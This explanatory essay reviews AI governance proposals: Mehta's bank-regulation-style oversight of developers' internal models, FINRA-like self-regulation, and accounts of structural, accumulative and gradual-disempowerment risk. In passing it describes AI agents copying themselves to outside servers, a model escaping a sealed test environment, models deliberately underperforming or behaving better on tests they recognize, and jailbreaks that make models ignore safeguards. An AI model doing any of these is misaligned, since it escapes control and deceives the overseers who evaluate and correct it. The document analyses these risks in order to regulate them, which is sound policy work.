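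The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, will require makers of ordinary software to deal with flaws throughout a product's life. This could do more about poor patching than another letter to banks, because banks depend on software makers to write the patches.

Restricting access to the most capable models can only allow more time for these repairs. The Bank cites evidence that open-weight models may be four to eight months behind the best restricted ones, and that users can often remove the open models' safeguards easily. If that gap is counted from April, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and December 2026, before the Bank's next stress test and a year before the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies.

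## A proposal to apply bank-stability tools to AI developers

Financial authorities cannot give orders to AI developers. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a separate system for overseeing developers, with tools borrowed from the rules that keep banks stable. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman suggested a forerunner, "technoprudential" governance, in 2023.

Mehta's single-author paper proposes a system and contains no experiments. Its thresholds are illustrative, and no government appears to have tried the system. But the paper includes formulas and a worked example, so readers can check what the system would require of a developer.

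The system covers models that developers use inside their own companies for research, testing and production. Mehta gives three reasons for starting there. Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so their own staff work with the most capable versions. Most existing rules take effect only when a product goes on sale. Developers also have the most direct control over their internal systems, so a trial there is practical. The Hugging Face break-in supports the first two reasons, because it involved an unreleased model in an internal test. But the triage model shared by a hundred hospitals would stay outside the system, at least until a second phase covered released products.

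### From a finding to a response

Mehta argues that people often discover a danger without anyone acting on it. In the first part of the system, therefore, finders look for dangers, a government coordinator receives their reports, and groups of defenders respond. This arrangement is adapted from a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists.

Suppose a contractor tests a developer's internal coding agent and discovers that it can copy itself to an outside server. The contractor is a "finder", a term that also covers the developer's own evaluators, independent researchers and government testers. The contractor files a report that describes the evidence, where the developer uses the agent, how secure the agent is, and how it scores on three measures of risk. Finders can report dangerous abilities such as hacking, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as theft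 of the model, and hidden faults in a model's goals or training, even if nobody has been harmed.

The coordinator then ranks the report by how much damage the agent could do, whether a breach has definitely occurred, and whether other developers have reported something similar. It passes the report to one of four defender groups, which deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. The groups include government evaluators, outside experts and developers' staff, who must step aside when a report concerns their own company. Each group has a plan ready, which might begin with cutting the agent off from the network. The most severe cases go to the National Security Council.

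In the United States, Mehta proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate them. Both are part of the Department of Commerce, and neither can currently compel developers to report AI incidents, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot that Congress could later turn into law.

### Three measures of risk

In the second part of the system, Mehta wants developers to apply stronger safeguards to riskier AI models. Basel III, the international bank rules that regulators drew up after the 2008 crisis, similarly weights a bank's assets by risk to set how much capital it needs. Suppose business loans count at full value, the safest government bonds count at zero, and a bank must hold capital worth 8% of the total. The bank would need €8 million of capital for €100 million of loans, but none for €100 million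 of bonds.

The first measure, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if its goals differed from the ones its developer intended:

effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the number of computing operations used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, with 1 for the most widely deployed model.

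The second measure counts the hours that expert "red-teamers" have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Each tester's hours count for less if the tester depends on the developer or has limited access:

weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access).

Access has a weight of 1 for testers who can examine the model's internal workings, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those with generous access through an ordinary software interface, and 0.2 for those with only basic access. An hour of testing with access to the model's internal workings therefore counts five times as much as an hour with only basic access. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders.

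The third measure, the alignment robustness score, rates from 0 to 1 how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. The tests check whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta does not give a formula for combining the results.

### What one developer would have to do

Mehta applies the measures to Model X, an invented research agent that about 400 people use inside a large AI company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot put code into use by itself. Its reach is 0.15, because only staff use it but its code feeds into the company's production software. The best estimate of its effective compute-at-risk is

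3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The company has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, however, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85. Its reach is also uncertain and could be 0.25. The system uses the highest plausible values:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵.

The top risk tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so uncertainty alone puts Model X into it. Mehta intends this as a penalty for secrecy. But in this example, even if the company disclosed all the tools and confirmed an autonomy of 0.70, the score would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵. To leave the top tier, the company would also have to reduce the uncertainty about the agent's reach.

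The weighted hours are as follows.

| Tester | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Models in the top tier need 1,000 weighted hours, so the company is 412 short. Its own team would need about 1,370 more hours to close the gap. The national institute could close it in 1,030 hours, or in 412 if the company gave it full access. This is a good feature of the formula, because the quickest way to comply is to let independent testers look inside the model.

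Model X has a robustness score of 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. It refuses harmful requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably during long tasks. To fix this, the company would have to change the model, not just test it for more hours.

Together, the three results trigger four controls. The company must block the agent from sending data to any destination not on an approved list. It must keep the agent's code out of production software until an independent audit is complete. It may not give the agent more users or tools. Independent evaluators must test the agent before the company can move it to a lower tier. These controls would be a real burden for a company that relies on the agent to build its next model.

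### What effective compute-at-risk would miss

Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the industry's leading systems. This is a serious flaw, although Mehta considers it an advantage because the scale keeps up with progress. If the most widely deployed model doubles its reach, Model X's reach falls from 0.15 to 0.075 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. If every developer doubles its models' reach at the same time, no score changes. The measure would therefore hide some of the industry-wide build-up of risk that the system is meant to detect. Measuring against a fixed year, as economists do with prices, would avoid this.

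The formula also gives models in sealed test environments a score near zero, because they have almost no reach. This is a problem because models can escape from such environments, as OpenAI's did. Mehta would set a small minimum reach for very capable models and recalculate the score whenever a model gained new connections. But even with the highest possible autonomy, a model with as much training as Model X would need a reach of about 0.17 to enter the top tier, so a small minimum would probably leave it in a lower one.

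A small model can never score highly, however many people depend on it. The hospitals' triage model, with 8 billion parameters, would take about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, so even with maximum autonomy and reach, its score would be about a hundredth of the top-tier threshold. This does little harm while the system covers only internal models, but Mehta would need a different formula for released products.

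### Six tools from bank regulation

Mehta adapts six bank-regulation tools for AI developers and calls all six tools Basel III mechanisms, but the last two come from other parts of financial regulation.

| Tool for banks | Version for AI developers | Closest thing that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that rises with risk | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models | No full equivalent |
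| Designation of systemically important banks | Designation of systemically important AI developers | The EU AI Act's category of models with systemic risk |
| Buffers that rise in a lending boom | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities surge | Nothing |
| Public disclosure | Published computing use, safety results and incident counts | Parts of the AI Act and voluntary company reports |
| "Living wills" for closing a failed bank | Plans for retiring or shutting down a dangerous model | Some developers' earlier promises to pause |
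| Technical staff at central banks | Government experts who can check developers' claims | The UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and the EU's AI Office |

Designation would apply to a whole company, while the AI Act designates individual models. Mehta would consider a company's capabilities, its share of computing power and how many other systems depend on it, but sets no numerical thresholds. A designated company would face stricter requirements in proportion to its overall size. Mehta wants designation to protect "the AI ecosystem", which is an odd choice, since the public has more reason to worry about hospitals and banks than about the AI industry. Politics can also undo designation. The United States tightened its rules for designating financial firms other than banks in 2023, and in 2026 its regulators proposed to reverse some of the changes.

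The coordinator would watch a "capability surge index" to decide when to tighten controls. The index combines recent growth in the designated developers' total compute-at-risk with two faster signals, which are models crossing agreed danger thresholds and the pace of improvement on tests of AI agents. If the index were high, the coordinator would have to explain publicly whether it was tightening the controls, but it would be free to decide either way. Bank regulators use a similar guide, the amount of credit relative to the size of the economy. The index is a useful answer to Crockett's question about which measurements should move the requirements. However, its main component has the same flaw as the compute-at-risk scale, so an industry-wide rise in autonomy or reach would show up mainly in the two faster signals.

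The case for loosening controls in quiet periods is weaker for AI than for banking. Banks can use capital built up in good years to absorb losses and keep lending, but past red-teaming gives an AI developer no similar reserve, and a dangerous model remains dangerous when progress slows. Mehta's argument is partly political, since rules that sometimes relax are more likely to survive a change of government. That may justify less paperwork in a quiet year, but not weaker isolation of a dangerous agent.

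Developers might also rush to pass a milestone before stricter controls arrive, or hide that they have passed it. Mehta would discourage this by basing most requirements on trends over recent weeks or months, so that no single day mattered much. But the coordinator could also tighten controls as soon as a model crossed a danger threshold. This makes sense for safety, but it restores the incentive to hide the result.

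Shutdown plans are the most promising of the six tools. A bank's living will explains how to close it without causing connected firms to fail. For Model X, the company would have to list the production software that depends on the agent's code and work out how its staff would manage without the agent. Writing the plan could reveal unnoticed dependencies. Mehta observes that Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause, but that a rewrite in February 2026 replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports. If Mehta's system later covered released models, a supplier would have to plan for a hundred emergency departments losing their triage software on the same night.

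### One jailbreak at two laboratories

The three measures describe one model at a time, as Mehta acknowledges. The comparison between developers is more clearly macroprudential. Suppose one laboratory reports that a certain type of jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) works on its internal agent, and another reports the same thing a week later. Unlike either laboratory, the coordinator would know of both failures and could warn the other developers. It would also take notice if several laboratories' models crossed the same danger threshold at about the same time.

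The coordinator would also look for links that could make models fail together. Mehta lists shared base models, cloud providers, tests, agent software and outside tools, as well as overlapping training data and staff who move between companies. The equivalents in banking are loans between banks and investments that many banks hold.

Some matches would be coincidences. Suppose each of six laboratories independently has a 10% chance of reporting a given type of jailbreak in a month. At least two would report it in about 11% of months, and with ten independent types, at least one such match would occur in about 70% of months. Mehta does not explain how the coordinator would tell coincidence from a shared weakness. The distinction hardly matters for a warning, because a jailbreak that has worked at two laboratories may well work at a third, and checking takes little effort. It would matter a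 great deal if a match led to restrictions on the whole industry.

Known links would not reveal every shared weakness either. Kim and colleagues found that models with no known connection can make almost identical errors, so the coordinator would have to run the same tests on every laboratory's models. It would also need better reports, since Mehta's outline of the reporting form does not include a system's base model, training data or suppliers. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems omits much the same information.

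Mehta concedes that most of these measurements do not exist yet and that bank regulators needed decades to build theirs. The design also stops short of Borio's approach, because it sets no limit on the industry's total risk.

### Where the banking analogy fails

Banks have balance sheets that auditors can check. If Bank A lends money to Bank B, the loan appears in both banks' accounts, so an error or a lie in one can show up in the other. There is no second record of a model's autonomy. Training compute can be partly checked this way, because a cloud provider keeps its own records of what a developer has used.

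Banks also have investors and lenders who watch them constantly. If a bank looks unsafe, its share price falls and it has to pay more to borrow, which can alert a supervisor. An AI developer's value depends mostly on its expected profits, and a dangerous ability might even increase that value.

A central bank can lend to sound banks in a panic, but nobody can do anything similar once a harmful AI system has spread. Mehta offers no substitute and concludes that prevention matters more. That is right but incomplete, because people who depend on AI can also prepare their own fallbacks.

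Finally, credit booms last for years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or months. Mehta therefore proposes shorter measurement periods and immediate triggers. These would help the coordinator react quickly, but an independent audit or a court challenge could still take longer than the surge it concerned.

Mehta raises the objection that the system might look as rigorous as bank regulation but lack the conditions that make bank rules work. The reply is that the system copies what the bank tools do, not their exact form, and that pilots would test the measures and could show that they don't work. This is convincing for shutdown plans and warnings between laboratories, which don't need a balance sheet or a market price.

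The case for the scores is much less convincing. The planned exercises would simulate events such as an insider stealing a model, and measure how quickly people responded, how many of the fixes they adopted, how long the breach lasted and how well they disclosed it. Such an exercise could show that the reporting system is too slow, but not that models with high compute-at-risk do more damage than others. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that a certificate issued at one moment fails for a system that keeps changing.

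Castellano argues in *Don't Call It a Failure* that financial regulation is itself unequipped to deal with the basic dynamics of systemic risk, in which a small event can escalate until essential services fail. If this is right, regulators may need to fix the bank-stability tools before applying them to AI developers.

### Gaming, incumbents and abuse of power

Mehta considers manipulation of the scores the design's most important structural weakness. Banks have long been similarly tempted to choose assumptions that make their assets look safer, so regulators set a floor. If a standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 million, the bank must use at least €72.5 million, even if its own model produces €50 million. For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publishing both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties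 for false reports.

These measures could work fairly well for autonomy and reach, since an auditor can count an agent's tools and users. They would work less well for the robustness score, because a developer could train a model on problems that resemble the tests, and a model that recognized a test might behave better than usual. Mehta cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize, and uses it to argue for independent testers with deep access. But the formula rewards independence and access only when it counts hours, not when it rates behaviour.

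Expensive rules can also protect large companies from competitors that cannot afford to comply. Mehta would put the heaviest requirements on the biggest developers and help smaller ones with grants, free compliance tools and supervised trials. This mostly addresses the concern for small companies, but a newcomer that trained one very large model could still struggle to find enough independent testers. Mehta also wants developers to help set the thresholds. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, warns that established companies have an interest in setting such thresholds to their own advantage.

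The most worrying possibility is that the government abuses the system. A coordinator that knew every laboratory's secrets could spy on the laboratories, demand hidden access to their models, or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Recent events make this concern more than theoretical. Thomas reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The department lifted the controls after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The department may have had good reasons for the controls, but Mehta's proposal would also give it confidential reports about unreleased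 models.

Mehta's reply to this objection is the weakest of the three. Mehta proposes strong protections: legal limits on how officials may use the reports, minimal data collection, an oversight board, court review, and an expiry date unless lawmakers renew the system. Most of these require legislation, and the pilot would start without it. Mehta wants to build the protections into the pilot from the beginning, but a voluntary agreement cannot create penalties for officials. The design also connects the reporting system to export controls, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to use the reports only for safety. Mehta admits that the protections would reduce the danger but not remove it.

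### Could the industry supervise itself?

One way to limit the government's power is to have a private body do most of the regulating. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, in this case American securities brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan.

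Thomas describes such a body in more detail. It would cover every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, so the company behind Model X would have to join. The body's staff would test models before use, including those used internally, and audit how developers trained and monitored them. Independent board members would outnumber the industry's by two or three. A federal supervisor would approve the body's rules, hear appeals and write its own rules if the body failed to act. Thomas argues that a private board would be better protected from political pressure than any agency, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

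In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, Graham Steele (2026) draws the opposite lesson from finance. He accepts that self-regulatory bodies could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing", and he warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

Before the 2008 crisis, companies that sold mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate those securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy see the same conflict of interest in a body that AI companies pay to evaluate their models, so they want money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining what counts as safe. The companies could still pay for shared testing equipment.

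Schwarcz's argument about overgrazing also supports Steele. AI developers have a reason to police one another, because one company's disaster could lead to strict laws for all of them. They have less reason to prevent a hundred hospitals from failing together, since patients would suffer most of the harm. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, an article by the law professor Saule Omarova, argues for industry-wide self-regulation to control systemic risk in finance, but she would make the industry directly responsible for protecting the public from crises. That duty is far heavier than the one in Google's plan for AI, under which developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release.

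Thomas's design partly answers Steele because the supervisor could overrule the industry, but the balance may not last. The Cato Institute recounts that Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934, then greatly expanded the SEC's power over them in 1975 after gaps appeared. The Constitution also requires close public control of private bodies that can force a company out of business. If government control over an AI body grew in the same way, the political pressure Thomas wants to avoid could return through the supervisor.

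The balance could also shift towards the industry. Thomas cites FINRA's board, which has twelve public members and ten from the industry, as a protection against capture. In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority.

Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Mehta suggests that a public coordinator could collect those regulators' reports and look for patterns across the industry. This combination seems better than purely private or purely public oversight, because private experts can test a single model well, but only someone with access to all the results can see two laboratories failing in the same way. The coordinator would need the power to demand those results, and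 no private regulator should be able to win customers by offering laxer oversight.

The United States has not moved far in this direction. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body, but the effort had stalled. By October, President Trump had what he called a "morally binding" accord with AI companies. According to Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

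## Proposals aimed at gradual and society-wide harm

A private standards body or a government coordinator would mainly look for AI models that might do something dangerous. But AI could also harm a society gradually, even if every model works as its developer intended and nobody misuses any of them. Several scholars have described how this could happen, and others have proposed laws broad enough to address it.

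### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm, for example by faking a politician's voice. In an accident, a system does something its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances so that even careful, well-meaning decisions can end badly.

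One historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start and widen the war even though the trains worked as designed. AI could similarly affect nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden submarines and missiles easier to find, a government afraid of losing them might escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

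A risk is probably structural if replacing one of the people involved with someone more careful would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

The categories overlap, however. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. This accident had structural causes, as many others probably do. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category limited to risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The idea of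 structural causes is more useful for choosing remedies. Better engineers might have helped in Uber's case, but so would a safety rule that applied to both Uber and its competitors.

### Two accounts of how harm builds up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks of human extinction or permanent decline. A decisive catastrophe might involve a superintelligent AI seizing control of the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

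In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance is widespread. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout.

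Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world economy recovered.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline in human influence that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot neglect people's interests for long. AI could remove that dependence, which would also weaken people's ability to steer. A strike, for instance, has little effect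 on an employer that can do without the strikers.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. This would be hard to notice, since economic growth, crime figures and public services could all improve. In absolute disempowerment, people might be unable to afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

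The harms in the two accounts require different defences. Backup power and well-prepared hospitals could stop the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario from becoming a collapse, but they would do little about a slow loss of influence.

### How a government could come to need its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about governments with competition between companies. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that uses cheaper and faster AI, so more companies replace their workers. Wages then fall as a share of national income. In the United States, that share has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

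This changes where taxes come from. Suppose a country's income is €1,000 billion a year, of which 60% goes to wages and 40% to profits, and the government taxes both at 30%. It collects €180 billion from wages and €120 billion from profits. AI then doubles the country's income, but wages fall to 20% of it. The government collects €120 billion from wages and €480 billion from profits. Its revenue has doubled, but the share from wages has dropped from 60% to 20%.

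Such a government has less to gain from educating its citizens and more reason to please the companies that fund it. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people.

Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Even a dictator's soldiers and police can refuse orders or side with protesters, but AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove this limit on government power. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to write and interpret the laws, but the government would risk less by ignoring voters.

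The obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and give people an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which traces a shorter path from job losses to people who cannot afford to live, also focuses much of its proposed response on this late stage, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments would make citizens depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. This is a good reason to protect political rights alongside the payments, but not to withhold them.

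They also suggest that lawmakers require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and subsidize human work in important sectors. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that adopted them could fall behind. In their view, "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

The argument is weakest where it infers that people who lose economic power will also lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs human workers, officials and police. No state has ever been able to function without people in these roles, so historical examples cannot settle the question.

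### Signs of gradual harm

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people have over the economy, culture and government. The table lists some of their indicators, a worrying change in each, and a harmless reason that change might occur.

| Indicator | Worrying change | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of national income | A fall, as AI replaces workers | A temporary rise in profits |
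| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A rise, as managers lose control | Managers delegate choices they could easily take back |
| Share of popular content created mainly by people | A fall, as culture depends less on people | Artists use AI as a tool, and researchers classify the results as AI's |
| Complexity of laws | A rise, until citizens cannot follow them | Laws deal with more complicated subjects |

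Kulveit and colleagues do not say what level of any indicator would be dangerous. They leave tipping points to future research, along with the question of how to distinguish useful help from a loss of human influence. Wages have a long statistical record, but researchers who start measuring AI's role in company decisions now will have little earlier data to compare it with.

Narrower indicators could be easier to interpret. Suppose nurses at the hundred hospitals overrule the shared triage model in 8% of cases in its first year and 1% in its fifth. The model may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking it. Hospitals could find out by giving nurses practice cases in which the model is wrong. If the nurses caught 90 of 100 errors in the first year but only 40 in the fifth, they would have lost much of their ability to correct the model, even if no patient had yet been harmed.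 A regulator could respond by requiring regular shifts without the software.

Kasirzadeh suggests a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She also suggests central oversight of the most advanced AI. She leaves open how to set the critical thresholds.

### Licences before development

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose much broader regulation than any existing AI law. They call it "systemic" because it would cover AI as a technology, from research onward, as well as its uses. The harms that concern them range from discrimination and unemployment to human extinction, and many would occur without a system breaking down. They argue that separate laws for each harm would leave gaps, because people use general-purpose models in ways the developers never planned.

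A regulator could require companies to get a licence before developing a new AI system or applying AI in a new context. The regulator would review the system's design, objectives, training, testing and release. Depending on the system, the company might have to justify the system's safety and accuracy or explain what it would do in a disaster. The regulator could allow valuable, low-risk uses and refuse others. AI that improves itself or acts with great autonomy might be banned.

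Arbel and colleagues use a mistake at OpenAI to show why review should begin so early. A programming error reversed the score a model received during training, so it learned to write the kind of text that people rated lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think this should count as a major accident.

Arbel and colleagues defend this caution with the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that AI without licences brings a benefit of 100 if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe, while with licences the benefit is 60 and the worst loss is 50. A regulator following maximin would require licences whatever the odds. One who wanted the best average result would require them only if the chance of catastrophe was above about 4%. Maximin is therefore easiest to defend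 when nobody can estimate that chance, which is how Arbel and colleagues see AI, though they do not think a large disaster is likely.

Licences are less suited to gradual harm. Arbel and colleagues treat job losses as a danger of the technology itself, but a regulator would have no obvious reason to refuse a safe and accurate bookkeeping system, and the next thousand applications could look just as harmless. The regulator would also treat the hundredth hospital to adopt a triage model much like the first, unless it kept count and could add conditions as the total grew.

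### Preparing for surprises

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) is mainly about large harms that are hard to predict. The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" for an unexpected event with extreme effects that seems easy to explain afterwards. One of Kolt's examples is an attack on AI systems that control aviation, but the paper also covers slower damage, such as chatbots that distort public debate.

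Kolt draws on a problem that David Collingridge described for all new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it easily. A hospital can stop using a triage model in the first month, but after ten years, few of its nurses may have experience working without one.

Kolt wants governments to anticipate large harms, combine unrelated safeguards, design oversight that can keep up with AI, keep testing new rules, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The safeguards should be unrelated so that one can catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangers independently, together they miss only 0.1%. If they share a weakness, they could all miss the same 10%.

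| Who would act | Arbel and colleagues | Kolt |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Get approval before development and new uses; pay for safety research | Audit their own systems and report the results; restrict risky access |
| Regulators | Review each stage from design to release | Measure new capabilities as they appear; test rules and replace those that fail |
| Chipmakers and cloud companies | Infrastructure providers appear in registries | Check customers, or confirm that they meet safety standards |
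| Private auditors | No specific role | Compete to inspect developers |
| Employees and the public | Report unsafe research; sue over harm | Report dangers with legal protection; earn rewards for finding flaws |

Kolt's most practical example is a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems. Regulators would randomly vary the payments to see which produced the best reports, and would plant flaws to see whether anyone found them. Few proposals in this field include such a clear test of whether they work. However, the method suits software flaws better than societal harms, since regulators cannot plant a small loss of public trust to test whether anyone reports it.

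Kolt also criticized the draft EU AI Act for protecting individual consumers more than social institutions, a gap that the final Act partly closed.

### Compensation and hidden choices

Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that lawmakers who treat AI's harms as risks also adopt assumptions from older fields of regulation. They tend to assume that people will use the technology and that the law should fix it, so they may never ask whether people should use it at all. They give more weight to harms that are easy to count, and can make a political choice look like a technical calculation. They also focus on society as a whole, which can hide severe harm to a few people.

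Suppose the triage model saves 200 lives a year but causes 20 deaths among women whose heart attacks it misses. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve it. The law might do nothing for the families of those 20 women, because risk regulation usually does not compensate victims.

Arbel and colleagues' proposal avoids some of these problems because its regulator could refuse a licence and injured people could sue. Kaminski herself counts the approval of medicines and nuclear reactors as precautionary forms of risk regulation. Her criticism therefore applies most strongly to lighter rules, such as those that only require companies to assess a system's impact. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a summary of her argument, urges regulators to use a wider range of tools.

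Lawsuits would probably do little about gradual harm. Kaminski acknowledges that privacy victims are unlikely to win compensation when many small harms add up and their causes are unclear. Citizens whose government slowly became less responsive would find it even harder to identify someone to sue.

### Risks that nobody can calculate

Howell, of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that nobody can manage unknowable outcomes as risks, and prefers rules for specific uses. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, where people can measure the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. A regulator of medical software can count missed heart attacks and compare the software with doctors, but nobody can do the same for the future of democracy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI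 in a way that ends in extinction. Nobody can check that estimate against a record of similar cases, while broad rules can delay useful products now.

Both Kolt and Arbel et al. agree that the odds are unknown, so they turn to maximin. But maximin requires a regulator to know the worst outcome of each policy. Strict rules could also have a terrible worst outcome if they blocked an AI system that would have stopped a pandemic. Arbel et al. reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, although it might then be too late to develop the system.

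This part of Howell's objection is strong, but under rules for specific uses, a health regulator and a bank regulator could each approve the same model without either noticing how much of the country had come to depend on it.

The best response to both problems is to prepare in ways that help whatever happens. Keeping nurses able to sort patients without software helps during an outage or a cyberattack, and it also slows the gradual loss of skill. Kaminski suggests similar measures, including emergency training and fixed thresholds for shutting a system down.

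Some public money is available for this kind of work. In May 2024, the British government announced £8.5 million in research grants for "systemic AI safety", through what is now the AI Security Institute. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project. Grants of that size can pay for useful studies, but not for training staff across a health service. A good measure of success would be how many hospitals can treat emergency patients safely for a day without AI.

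### Who decides what counts as harm

People disagree about which social changes are harmful, as The Future Society's experts did about job losses from automation. Kulveit and colleagues want to track close relationships between people and AI, but a lonely person might consider such a relationship an improvement. Regulators who called it a harm would be judging how people should live, which is the kind of political choice that Kaminski warns can look technical.

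The idea of disempowerment suggests a more neutral standard, which is whether people could still reverse a change if they wanted to. A hospital can return to human triage as long as its nurses keep their skills. A government can restrict AI companies more easily if it does not depend on them for most of its revenue. This standard leaves people free to choose AI. Somebody must still decide how reversible a change has to be, and an elected parliament has a better claim to do so than a technical agency.

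Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. underestimate how much people would resist. In Jedlička's reading, the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas real societies protest and change course. Fear of AI might even cause serious conflict before AI itself did much damage, just as a false rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

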